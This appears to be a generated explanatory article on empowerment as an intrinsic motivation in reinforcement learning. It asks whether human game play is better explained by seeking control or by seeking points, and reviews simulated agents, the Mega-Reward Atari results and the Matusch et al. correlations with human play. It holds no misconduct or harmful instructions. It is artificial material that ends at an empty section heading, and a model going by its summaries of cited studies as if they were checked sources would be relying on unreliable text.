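# Empowerment and human play: do people seek control or points?

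## Empowerment, task reward and the question of what players want

Empowerment is a measure, from information theory, of how much an agent's actions can influence what that agent later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a general-purpose drive that an animal or a robot could pursue when it had no particular task. Psychologists and AI researchers have since asked whether this drive also describes how people play, and whether it does so better than the pursuit of points.

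In a hypothetical game like Minecraft, players earn one point for every block of wood. One player stays among the trees and chops. Another chops for a minute, makes a workbench and a pickaxe from the wood, and walks to the hills, where there is no wood and so no points to earn. The second player is doing badly by the score, but she can now mine stone and use it to make a furnace, so she has far more options than the first player. An observer who assumed she wanted points would have predicted more chopping, while one who assumed she wanted control over what happens next would have predicted the walk to the hills.

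Whether score or control better predicts how people play depends partly on the definition of control, since researchers use several mathematical ones that give different results even in simple cases. Curiosity is another rival explanation, and it would also account for her going to the hills.

### Reward, policy and intrinsic motivation

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) describe the standard framework in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, then receives a new state and a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The agent searches for the policy that collects the most reward in the long run, with later rewards usually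 counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

Task reward is any reward signal defined by a game or its designers. It is normally the score, or a signal that the player has finished a level or fetched an object. A research environment typically has only one task reward, but *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) points out that a person could sensibly pursue many other goals in Minecraft or in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms collecting keys and other objects.

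In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) take their definition of intrinsic motivation from the psychologists Ryan and Deci, who say a person is intrinsically motivated when she does something for its own satisfaction and not for some separate consequence. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

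AI researchers borrowed the idea of intrinsic motivation from psychology and expressed it mathematically. An intrinsic objective, such as empowerment, is a quantity that an agent can calculate from its own actions and observations, and so can pursue without any outside reward. This doesn't exactly match the psychologists' sense, in which someone who chases a high score for fun is intrinsically motivated even though they are maximising task reward. So even if score-seeking fitted a player's behaviour perfectly, it wouldn't explain why the player cares about the score.

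### What empowerment measures

Klyubin and colleagues asked how evolved animals manage to behave sensibly in situations that their ancestors seldom met. Death provides little useful feedback, since it comes rarely and too late for the animal concerned. They guessed that some local, all-purpose utility function guides animals instead. They noticed that several narrower candidates, such as sugar around a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, all widen the range of things that the creature can go on to do. Players of the board game Othello had found the same principle when they learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

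Similar ideas had appeared earlier. Salge and colleagues mention the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, whose maxim was to act so as to increase the number of choices, and the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued that people learn to avoid states in which their actions have random effects or none. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), opens with an everyday example: most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

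Counting an agent's available actions doesn't measure its control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) observe in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that an agent with a hundred different actions has no control if it always perceives the same result. An agent can also lack control because one action can lead to several results. Information theory handles both problems by treating an action as a message. Suppose a friend can see the screen but not the player's hands, and tries to guess which button the player pressed. The player has more control when the friend can guess more reliably and tell more buttons apart from what the screen shows.

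Mutual information puts a number on this. Write A for the action and S′ for the state that follows. The entropy H(S′) is the uncertainty about what comes next, in bits: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for four equally likely outcomes. Then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the friend knows the action. The first term is large when many different things happen. The second is small when each action has a predictable result. Control needs both, variety and reliability.

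The amount also depends on how often the player presses each button, and Klyubin and colleagues remove that dependence by taking the best case. Empowerment in a state s is the maximum over all possible action distributions p(a):

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | S = s).

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information that a communication channel can carry. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its senses. Four small cases show how it works.

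- A dead end in the strict sense, such as a sealed pit where every button leaves the player standing: there is one possible outcome, so E = 0 bits.
- A junction with four exits, each of which leads somewhere different every time: E = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gets the same figure for the middle cell of a small grid with moves up, down, left and right.
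- A two-way switch that does the opposite of what the player chose 10% of the time: with even use of both positions, H(S′) is 1 bit and the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so E is about 0.53 bits.
- A set of buttons that each bring about something at random, with the same odds whichever the player presses: plenty happens, but the screen tells the friend nothing, so E = 0 bits.

If the faulty switch fails one time in ten, the player loses nearly half of their control. If it fails half the time, they have none. If it always does the opposite of what the player chooses, control is back at a full bit, because the player can press the other side. Unreliable ground also reduces control. In the grid world of *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), empowerment is low on slippery ice, where the agent can't control where it ends up.

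None of this implies that any living thing calculates its empowerment. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that the agent actually computes its empowerment, from a weak one, that it merely behaves as if it did. For biology they propose only the weak one, and their wording limits it to behaviour in the absence of specific goals. A scored game supplies a specific goal, so if empowerment failed to predict play there, that would not refute the original hypothesis. Free play without a score is much closer to the behaviour the hypothesis describes.

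### Options that a player has and options that a player uses

Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as a maximum, so it depends on the player's situation, not on how she acts. A player at the four-way junction has 2 bits of empowerment whether she tries every exit or always goes north. This quantity is called potential empowerment.

Realised empowerment uses the player's actual choice probabilities instead of maximising over all possible ones. Someone who always goes north realises 0 bits at the junction, because the friend at the screen learns nothing from a choice that was certain. Someone who divides her visits evenly between two exits realises 1 bit. A player who goes north 70% of the time and takes each of the other three exits 10% of the time realises about 1.36 bits. Only an even split over all four exits reaches 2 bits, and no pattern of play can exceed the potential value, as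 Belikov states explicitly. Matusch and colleagues describe the difference as having many options versus using many options.

In skilled play, a player's realised empowerment can differ greatly from the control she has. An expert who has worked out the best move in every position makes that move every time, so her realised empowerment falls toward zero however much control she has. A beginner who mashes the buttons at random in a responsive game may well score high. The two can also differ when an agent is seeking control. Salge and colleagues stress in their 2014 paper that an empowerment-driven agent does not follow the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity. It heads for the state that would give it the most influence. If it walks straight down a corridor to reach the four-way junction, its actions are predictable and it realises no empowerment on the way. A low realised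 value is therefore weak evidence that a player doesn't care about control.

### How far ahead to look

A pickaxe hardly changes what a player can bring about in the next half-second. Its value comes fifty or five hundred steps later, so a one-step measure would miss most of it. Klyubin and colleagues therefore define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what the agent senses at the end of the sequence.

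Their grid worlds show what the horizon does. On an open plain, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 different cells in n steps, and when every move works its empowerment is just the logarithm of that number: 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two, 5.93 for five. Every cell of the plain is as good as every other. In a maze of ten cells by ten the values spread out. One-step empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits, and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41, with the higher values mostly in cells from which the rest of the maze is close. (The floor of 1 bit in the one-step case is an ordinary cul-de-sac, where the agent can still choose between staying and backing out.)

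The same paper adds a box to the plain. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can now control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent can't sense the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push it. Empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive, so anyone who computes it has to decide what the agent perceives. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, had to make this decision for Crafter, a small Minecraft-like game. They counted only changes in the player's inventory, because counting control over the exact level of health would include the agent's ability to make itself ill. With human players, the researcher has to guess what they notice and care about, and a poor guess can make a player who seeks control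 look aimless.

A last choice is whether the agent can respond to feedback. In the original definition, it fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) traces how Capdepuy (2011) relaxed this requirement so that the agent can react to what it sees along the way. For example, if a gate opens and shuts unpredictably, a player who can watch it gets through more or less when she likes, but one who must commit to her moves beforehand gets through only by luck. This "closed-loop" version seems more natural for people, who watch the screen as they play, but it is harder to compute.

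### Input entropy and information gain

Two other intrinsic objectives compete with empowerment as accounts of play. Input entropy is how widely and evenly an agent's experience spreads over different observations:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of its time that the agent spends looking at observation x. It is high for a player who sees many screens about equally often. Information gain is how much an agent's experience teaches it about how its environment works, that is, its uncertainty about the rules before playing minus its uncertainty afterwards.

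All three tend to rise together in an ordinary game. The player with the pickaxe sees new landscapes and learns new recipes while she widens her options. A room with three machines separates them. The first machine is a television that shows one of sixteen pictures at random whatever the player presses, and she knows this. The second is a panel of four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp, and she knows which button lights which lamp. The third is a box with ten levers, none of which does anything. As far as she knows, each lever has an even chance of working, independently of the others, and a working lever would ring a bell.

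An hour at the television yields 4 bits of input entropy, no information gain and no empowerment. An hour at the panel, with all four buttons used equally, yields 2 bits of input entropy, 2 bits of realised empowerment and no information gain. Ten pulls at the levers yield 10 bits of information gain, because they settle ten even-odds questions, but no input entropy or empowerment, because nothing ever changes. The television therefore scores highest on input entropy, the panel on empowerment and the levers on information gain. If the panel's third lamp gave a point each time it lit, a player who wanted points would press the third button for the whole hour. She would earn the highest possible task reward, and her input entropy, information gain and realised empowerment would all be zero, although the panel would still offer her 2 bits of potential empowerment.

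Researchers have met versions of these machines in practice. *From Curiosity to Competence* describes the "noisy TV problem", in which agents that seek novelty or information get stuck on random, uncontrollable stimuli. An ideal learner who knew the pictures were random would gain nothing from them, but practical methods often reward surprise itself, and random pictures remain surprising. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the dead levers, in which a player can achieve a high information gain by trying every action everywhere, even when most actions do nothing.

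Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it gives an agent no reason to explore for exploration's sake. Salge and colleagues concede in the 2013 introduction that an agent with high empowerment where it stands is well off by this measure, even if it knows little about its surroundings. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity. If they are right, people should show some mixture of drives, and testing single drives against each other may be the wrong approach.

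### One word, several quantities

Studies of play use "empowerment" for different quantities, though some of the variation is only in the labels. Matusch and colleagues' "realised empowerment" is close to Belikov's "on-policy empowerment" and to the "action empowerment" of *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026). Ji and colleagues' "effective empowerment" applies the idea to whole patterns of behaviour, while the others apply it to single actions.

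Other differences between the measures are real. Lidayan and colleagues, who watched children and adults play Crafter, compute a channel capacity, but only from the transitions each player has experienced, so an option the player never tried hardly counts. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studies *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements to make new ones, and defines an element's empowerment as the number of distinct elements it can help to make. In research on flow, the state of being absorbed in an activity, Melnikoff and colleagues (2022) look at how much the means a person uses tells you about the end she reaches. Outside the study of play, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that Du and colleagues (2020), who wanted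 an AI assistant to raise a human's empowerment, used the diversity of reachable final states in place of the channel capacity.

| Quantity called empowerment | What the number describes | Unit | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity from actions to later observations | A situation | Bits | Klyubin and colleagues |
| Channel capacity estimated from a player's own transitions | A player's experience so far | Bits | Lidayan and colleagues |
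| Mutual information under the player's actual choices | A player's behaviour | Bits | Matusch and colleagues |
| Number of elements that an element can help to make | An object in the game | A count | Brändle and colleagues |
| Mutual information between means and ends | An activity | Bits | Melnikoff and colleagues |

Even the most similar of these measures don't convert neatly into one another. In *Little Alchemy 2* the element "human" can lead to 83 others and "alien" to just one. If a player could pick freely and reliably among the results, "human" would offer log₂ 83, or about 6.4 bits, and "alien" would offer none. Counts and bits rank the elements in the same order but space them differently. Going from 40 possible products to 80 adds 40 to the count but only one bit to the capacity, so a model that uses these values to predict choices will give different predictions depending on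 the scale. The count also assumes that the player has every possible partner, whereas a player who has just made "human" may own only a few of the elements that combine with it.

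## Simulated players that seek control instead of points

An artificial player that chooses every move by empowerment shows what control-seeking play would look like and where it would differ from playing for points. This gives researchers predictions, some of them unusual enough to look for in human play. The player's behavior is not itself evidence of what people want, because a programmer chose its goal.

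### How an agent picks a move

In a game without chance, an agent can compare the empowerment of two positions simply by counting the different states it could reach from each. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, set out the procedure for a Minecraft-like world of blocks:

1. The agent simulates each move it could make now, which gives it a set of possible next states.
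2. From each of those states it simulates sequences of n further moves, and notes what it would observe at the end of each sequence.
3. It removes duplicates and counts the different observations that remain.
4. It makes the move that leads to the state with the highest count, then starts again from there.

This procedure doesn't use points, but the agent needs a simulator that gives the result of any move, which a person opening a new game doesn't have. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, Anthony (2017) calls this a "God view" of the world and lists it among the problems with empowerment, though he adds that an imperfect model also works, with some drawbacks.

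In the block world, the agent has twelve actions: it can step in four directions, take or place a block in six, wait, or destroy the block it carries. It perceives only its own position. Lava kills it, and a dead agent's actions change nothing, so its empowerment is zero. In one test, the agent starts on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. Crossing earns no points, but an agent that looks ten steps ahead can reach far more positions by crossing than by staying on the platform, so the procedure should send it across.

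### Why the calculation grows so fast

Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. With twelve actions, there are 20,736 possible four-step sequences, which a computer can check one by one. There are 61,917,364,224 ten-step sequences, too many for Salge and colleagues to check them all.

The simplest remedy is to sample sequences of moves at random. At the bridge, the agent could simulate at most 10,000 moves, enough for roughly a thousand ten-step sequences. To cross, it has to start with four particular moves, which a random sequence does about once in 20,736 attempts, so most searches never discover the far side. The agent that sampled at random set off towards the bridge in only 2 of 100 runs.

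Tree search spends the same budget more selectively. It stores the moves already tried as branches of a tree and keeps returning to the branch with the highest value of

(different states found ÷ visits) + 0.01 × √(log(total visits) ÷ visits).

The first term favours branches that keep leading to new states, and the second sends the search back to branches it has neglected. With these terms alone, the agent still made the right first move at the bridge less than 5% of the time. Salge and colleagues then added three refinements: extra credit for states that no neighbouring branch had reached, a count of the states passed along the way, and a check of every possible last move. With all three, the agent headed for the bridge in only 52% of runs, even though it sought nothing but control, so a player who ignores a valuable option may simply have failed to find it.

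Anthony describes another way to reduce computation, which works because many sequences end in the same state. After each added step, the agent keeps one sequence for each state it can reach and drops the rest. The work then grows with the number of states, which is usually far smaller than the number of sequences. In one of his puzzles, four possible moves over 14 steps give 268 million sequences but only 229 different end states.

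### Ghosts and boxes

*General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2014) tested empowerment on two familiar games with the score removed. In its version of Pac-Man, three ghosts hunt the player through a maze with no pellets. The researchers recorded how long the player survived, but they didn't give it survival as a goal.

The plain version of their agent did badly. It ranked sequences of moves by how much they added to the range of states it could currently reach, and a state in which the ghosts had caught it counted as much as any other. It didn't try to escape, and planning further ahead made no difference. The researchers then added a second horizon. After planning n steps exactly, the agent roughly forecasts how much it could influence in the m steps after that, so sequences that end in death rank lower. Even a one-step forecast made the agent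 survive longer, and longer forecasts improved survival further. These results are averages over 100 games from each of three starting positions.

The improved agent also did something its makers hadn't expected. It stepped back and forth between two cells until a ghost came right up behind it, then ran with the ghost following closely. Anthony at first thought this was a bug, but the agent was making the ghost predictable, since a ghost directly behind the player simply follows. The agent also kept the option of dying whenever it chose, which is another form of control. Players of other games call this "kiting", but Anthony and colleagues doubt that a person would think of it here. That makes it a useful prediction, since someone who only wanted to survive would have little reason to wait for a ghost.

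The other game was Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes around a small warehouse but not pull them. The researchers removed the target squares and put a box in front of a doorway. They let the agent plan four moves and keep two of the 256 possible sequences. With a three-step forecast, about 95% of the selected sequences pushed the box either to one side of the door or into the doorway. With a five-step forecast, the agent mostly stood next to the box without pushing it. From there, it could still push the box either way and reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the door at once. A player told to clear the door would have pushed the box. The longer forecast made the agent look more hesitant, although it was still seeking control.

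A harder puzzle had three boxes, each in its own small trap, and only 13 of the 268 million sequences retrieved a box as far as 14 steps allow. The agent could keep four sequences. In 100 runs, it kept a sequence that retrieved the first box 81 times, the second 43 times and the third 69 times. A player can no longer move a box that is stuck in a trap, so seeking control was enough for the agent to find what a person would probably see as the aim of the puzzle.

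Anthony and colleagues also checked that the agent sought control and not just room to move. They placed it on a wall between two similar rooms, and it could drop into either. At first it chose each room about half the time. Then they made the controls in the eastern room unreliable by switching around all the directions there in half of the runs. The agent now chose the western room in all 1,000 runs. An agent that instead counted open moves hardly changed its choices, because the eastern room offered as many moves as before.

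### Mega-Reward and Atari

These worlds are tiny, and their agents can simulate them perfectly. In the much more ambitious *Mega-Reward*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) built an agent to learn Atari games from the screen, without access to the score, by seeking control over the objects it sees. They claimed that it was the first such agent to play at a human level.

They distinguish direct control from latent control. Direct control is an action's immediate effect on the screen, such as the movement of the bat in *Breakout*. Latent control is a later effect, produced through other objects. The player moves the bat, which deflects the ball, so the ball comes partly under the player's control. In *Demon Attack*, the player's control extends from the gun to the bullets and then to the enemies.

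To measure this, the program divides the screen into a grid of 16 squares. One neural network looks at two successive frames and guesses which button the agent pressed. The squares that it relies on for the guess are the ones under direct control. Another network predicts each square from the squares of the previous frame, and so learns which parts of the screen affect which others. The program combines the two into a running total for each square:

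control now = direct control + 0.99 × (control over each earlier square × that square's influence on this one, summed over all squares).

The agent's reward at each step is the increase in this total across the whole screen. Song and colleagues present this reward as an alternative to empowerment, since it doesn't use channel capacity and isn't measured in bits. It tracks control the agent has actually exercised, so it resembles realised empowerment more than potential empowerment.

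They tested it on 18 games against six other agents that couldn't use the score. One sought empowerment, two sought novelty, two had rewards for reaching states unlike those their other strategies reached, and the last sought direct control only. Each agent trained for 80 million steps, and the researchers then looked up the points it had earned. A selection of the results:

| Game | Empowerment | Curiosity | Direct control only | Mega-Reward |
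|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −7.2 | −8.2 | −17.6 | −3.3 |
| *Breakout* | 201 | 145 | 125 | 225 |
| *Demon Attack* | 9,259 | 69 | 7,838 | 10,294 |
| *Up'n Down* | 8,358 | 8,002 | 60,528 | 124,423 |
| *Battle Zone* | 3,637 | 4,625 | 2,262 | 3,514 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 425 | 3,042 | 424 | 352 |

Mega-Reward came first in 13 of the 18 games. Song and colleagues speak of the "failure" of the empowerment agent, but by their own figures it beat the curiosity agent in the table in 12 games. (All the rivals also received Mega-Reward's map of controlled squares as an extra input, so they weren't entirely independent of it.)

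The claim of human-level play is generous. Mega-Reward scored well above professional human players in seven games and close to them in two, but fell short in the other nine. The comparison with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but trained on the real score is more striking. Mega-Reward clearly beat that agent in eight games and came close in two. This result is harder to interpret because, although the researchers say they masked the displayed score, their illustration of *Pong* lists the score among the things the agent controls once the opponent misses.

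Some failures follow from the definition. In games that flash the screen for a few seconds when the player dies, the agent learned that killing itself seemed to give it control over everything. In *Pitfall*, the camera moves with the player, so every square appeared to be under direct control and the measure stopped working.

Mega-Reward is now dated, and later studies have addressed narrower questions. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) added an empowerment-like bonus to the task reward in small grid worlds, so their agents sought points as well as control. They ran each agent ten times in each world. In a world of three connected rooms, the bonus sped up learning, but a curiosity bonus sped it up more. In a world with a key and a locked door, neither bonus made a significant difference over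 the full set of runs. The empowerment agent learned fastest in a world where it had to fetch a key and then a ball. The Crafter agents of Ji and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of flashing screens because they track only the inventory.

### Why control and score so often agree

An agent that can't see the score can still score well. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the rules of the games, which already contain much of the task. Pac-Man, for example, is a game of survival, and an agent that seeks control tries to survive because a dead player controls nothing. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed computer opponents that try to reduce the player's empowerment. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, they make the broader claim that progress in most games brings more options and influence: players gather resources and build units in strategy games, fill an inventory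 in role-playing games, and pick up stronger weapons in shooters.

This is plausible, but none of these researchers has counted how many games it holds for. Song and colleagues concede that their agent's score depends on it. If someone reversed the sign of every reward in a game, they note, an agent trained without the score would probably do worse than random play. It would play exactly as before, but the same actions would now lose points. A high score therefore shows that the designer rewarded what the agent was already doing, so the record of a person playing such a game well will usually fit both motives, seeking control and seeking points.

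### Where they part

In the simplest case where control and score conflict, gaining points leaves a player with fewer options. Suppose a player in a strategy game can spend all her gold on one of three buildings or keep it. She has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of one-step empowerment. One of the buildings is a monument that brings fifty points and does nothing else. If she buys it, she can only wait, so her empowerment falls to zero. A player who wants points buys the monument anyway, while one who wants control keeps the gold if she looks only one step ahead, or builds a barracks if she looks far enough ahead to count the soldiers she could train there.

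Sokoban is similar when a target square lies in a corner. The player must push a box there to score, but the box can then never move again, so a player who seeks control has a reason not to push it.

A player can also lose something valuable, such as health, without losing any options. In many games a wounded character moves and fights as well as a healthy one, so Guckelsberger and colleagues found that empowerment with a short lookahead wouldn't reflect the damage. They had to change the agent's model of the game so that its actions failed more often as its health fell. With half its health left, half of its actions would do nothing. With a long enough lookahead, empowerment would reflect the danger without this change.

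Control and points conflict most when scoring ends the game. In Massari and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earns one point and ends the episode. If the player can do nothing afterwards, the goal is worth as little to a control-seeker as death, and an agent with no other motive would avoid it. But if finishing a level opens a larger one, and the agent looks far enough ahead to see it, the agent would finish the level to gain control.

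Anthony ran into this problem with a gambling game. A gambler bets whole units of money, wins each bet with a probability of 0.4, and stops on reaching 16 units or going broke. An agent that seeks control has no reason to aim for 16 units, so Anthony added what he calls a "paradise" state. Once the gambler passes the target, every further bet wins, and the future becomes perfectly predictable. When the agent looked two bets beyond the current one, it chose an optimal bet for nine of the 15 possible balances. When it looked three bets beyond, it reproduced "bold play", in which the gambler stakes everything or just enough to reach the target, a strategy that mathematicians had already proved optimal. An observer couldn't tell from the bets alone whether the gambler wanted the money or the control that Anthony had attached to it.

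## Recorded play in Atari games and Minecraft, compared with artificial agents

Seeking control and seeking points often lead to the same moves, so a recording of one good player rarely separates the two motives. Matusch and colleagues instead compared recorded human play with the play of artificial agents that behave in very different ways, in work presented at a 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They measured how closely each agent resembled the human players, then looked for what the more human-like agents had in common. Task reward would be a good description of human play if those agents also scored the most points, while empowerment would be a better one if they exercised the most control.

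This is the best-known comparison of its kind in games with explicit scores. Input entropy and information gain did well, but empowerment only tied with task reward, and even that tie depends heavily on a single agent that does nothing.

### Four games and seven agents

Three of the games are from the Atari 2600 console. In *Breakout*, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. In *Seaquest*, which requires quick reactions but no long-term planning, the player steers a submarine, fights off sharks and other submarines that appear at random, and brings divers to the surface. *Montezuma's Revenge* requires planning because it gives points only for achievements such as finding a key or opening a door. The fourth game is Treechop, a Minecraft task that gives the player an axe and rewards collecting wood, with the same scoring as the earlier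 wood-chopping example.

The researchers chose agents that cover a wide range of behaviour:

- An inactive agent never presses a button.
- A random agent presses buttons at random.
- PPO, named after its learning algorithm, learns from task reward alone.
- ICM is a curiosity agent that seeks situations in which it can't predict the effect of its own actions.
- RND is another curiosity agent. It tries to predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network, which it does badly on unfamiliar screens, and it seeks the screens where it does badly.
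- Two further agents combine ICM or RND with task reward.

All seven agents played the Atari games, but the two ICM agents are missing from Minecraft, which leaves 26 pairs of agent and game. Each agent played for 100 million frames in each Atari game but only 12 million in Minecraft, because its simulator was slow. The measures cover an agent's whole lifetime, so they include the early period when a learning agent still plays badly.

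None of these agents seeks empowerment, so the study could only measure how much control each one happened to exercise while pursuing something else. Four of the seven pursue novelty, which Matusch and colleagues describe as a form of input entropy. The choice of agents therefore favors input entropy over empowerment in the comparison.

### How to measure overlap and control

Two screens in a video game are rarely identical in every pixel, so the researchers shrank each screen to a grid of 8 by 8 cells and sorted the brightness of each cell into one of four levels. They counted screens with the same resulting pattern as the same screen. An Atari image is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so each cell covers about 20 by 26 pixels, and a small object may not show up. Matusch and colleagues call this method naive because it ignores what the images mean.

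Human similarity is then the overlap between the screens that people reached and the screens that an agent reached. If H is the set of human screens and A the set of the agent's screens,

human similarity = |H ∩ A| ÷ |H ∪ A|.

The top is the number of screens that both reached, and the bottom is the number that at least one of them reached. This ratio is the Jaccard index. Suppose people reached screens 1 to 5 and an agent reached screens 3 to 8. They share three screens (3, 4 and 5) out of eight, so the similarity is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375. If the agent then reaches twelve more screens that no person reached, the similarity drops to 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15.

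Exploring more can therefore raise or lower an agent's score, because the agent is more likely to reach the screens that people reached but also reaches more screens that they didn't. An agent that reaches ten times as many screens as people did can't score above 0.1, even if it reaches every screen they did.

The ratio also ignores how often each screen came up, in what order, and which buttons led to it. A player who carries a key from the left side of a room to the right can produce the same set of screens as one who carries it back. Their similarity would be 1, even though they want different things.

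For empowerment, the researchers used the realised, one-step version. Write Xₜ for the reduced screen at time t and Aₜ for the button the agent presses then:

realised empowerment = I(Aₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = H(Aₜ | Xₜ) − H(Aₜ | Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁).

The first term is how uncertain an observer is about which button was pressed when she sees only the current screen. The second is how uncertain she is after also seeing the next screen. An agent scores well if its choices vary and each choice visibly changes the next screen.

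When agents played, the game also had a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new button and repeating the previous one, which is a standard way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence. This lowers realised empowerment considerably. In a two-button game where the screen would otherwise reveal which button was pressed, an agent that chose evenly at random would realise about 0.46 bits instead of 1.

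### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Matusch and colleagues compared the measures by their correlations across agents. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. These are the correlations with human similarity:

| Game | Agents | Task reward | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
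|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 7 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| *Seaquest* | 7 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 7 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft Treechop | 5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All games | 26 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Each figure in the bottom row equals the average of the figures above it, weighted by number of agents. These figures describe differences between agents within a game, not between games.

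Empowerment, an agent's control over the next screen, correlates more strongly with how human-like the agent's play is (0.66) than with its task reward, the points it earns (0.41). Input entropy and information gain also correlate more strongly with human similarity (0.89 and 0.79) than with task reward (0.54 and 0.49).

Empowerment and task reward are about equally good guides to human-like play (0.66 and 0.67). Empowerment is a better guide to human-like play than it is to points, but that doesn't make it a better guide to such play than points are. Similarly, height is a better guide to a person's weight than to their salary, but that doesn't make it a better guide to weight than waist size is.

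The paper's abstract names only input entropy and information gain as better guides to human similarity than reward. In the discussion section, however, Matusch and colleagues write that all the intrinsic objectives they studied correlate more strongly with human similarity than task reward does. They also recommend intrinsic objectives in general to anyone who wants agents that behave like human players. Their own table doesn't support the claim or the recommendation in the case of empowerment.

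The results for individual games don't break the tie. Empowerment does better than task reward in *Breakout* and *Seaquest* and worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* and Minecraft. Input entropy is the most consistent of the three, doing better than reward in all three Atari games and slightly worse in Minecraft. But a correlation across only five or seven agents is a very rough estimate, and the researchers present the per-game figures only as exploratory.

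They do describe the pooled correlations as statistically significant. But even if the 26 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 would run from about 0.37 to 0.83. The same few algorithms recur in every game, so the pairs aren't independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### What the agents did

The values behind these correlations show more clearly what the measures capture. Here "overlap" is human similarity as a percentage, and "control" is realised empowerment on the paper's scale.

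| Agent | *Breakout*: overlap | control | *Seaquest*: overlap | control | *Montezuma*: overlap | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0.00% | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| Random | 2.47% | 0.40 | 0.31% | 0.61 | 0.69% | 0.13 |
| ICM | 3.46% | 0.40 | 0.34% | 0.40 | 0.63% | 0.26 |
| RND | 3.46% | 0.39 | 0.35% | 0.40 | 0.81% | 0.17 |
| PPO | 3.17% | 0.35 | 0.15% | 0.87 | 0.70% | 0.14 |
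| ICM with reward | 3.46% | 0.35 | 0.37% | 0.68 | 0.75% | 0.19 |
| RND with reward | 2.63% | 0.28 | 0.32% | 0.60 | 1.20% | 0.14 |

No agent came close to reaching the same screens as people. The highest overlap in the table is about 3.5%, and in *Seaquest* none exceeds 0.4%. In Minecraft the best agent's overlap was roughly 0.004%. The study therefore ranks agents by small differences between low overlaps.

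In *Breakout*, the agent that presses buttons at random has the most realised empowerment. Nearly every button moves the paddle, so random play has an immediate, visible effect. The agent therefore exercises plenty of control without choosing its actions to gain it.

*Seaquest* is the most awkward case for the idea that people seek empowerment. PPO, which pursues only points, has the highest control of any agent in the game but the lowest overlap with human play of any agent that acts, less than half that of random button-pressing. Matusch and colleagues think PPO's high control makes sense because most of the meaningful actions in *Seaquest* involve scoring.

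In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND with reward earned 4.24 points per step on the paper's scale, four times as many as the next agent. It also had by far the largest overlap with people, although its control was close to the lowest of the active agents. Skill is a likely explanation for the overlap. The rooms beyond a locked door appear only in the recordings of players who can open it, so an agent that gets further will share more screens with experienced people, whatever its motive.

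The Minecraft agents hardly learned to play. PPO earned 0.0012 points per step, the same as the random agent, and RND with reward earned slightly fewer. The correlation of 0.96 between reward and human similarity in Minecraft therefore comes from agents that had barely begun to collect wood and one that stood still.

### Without the agent that never acts

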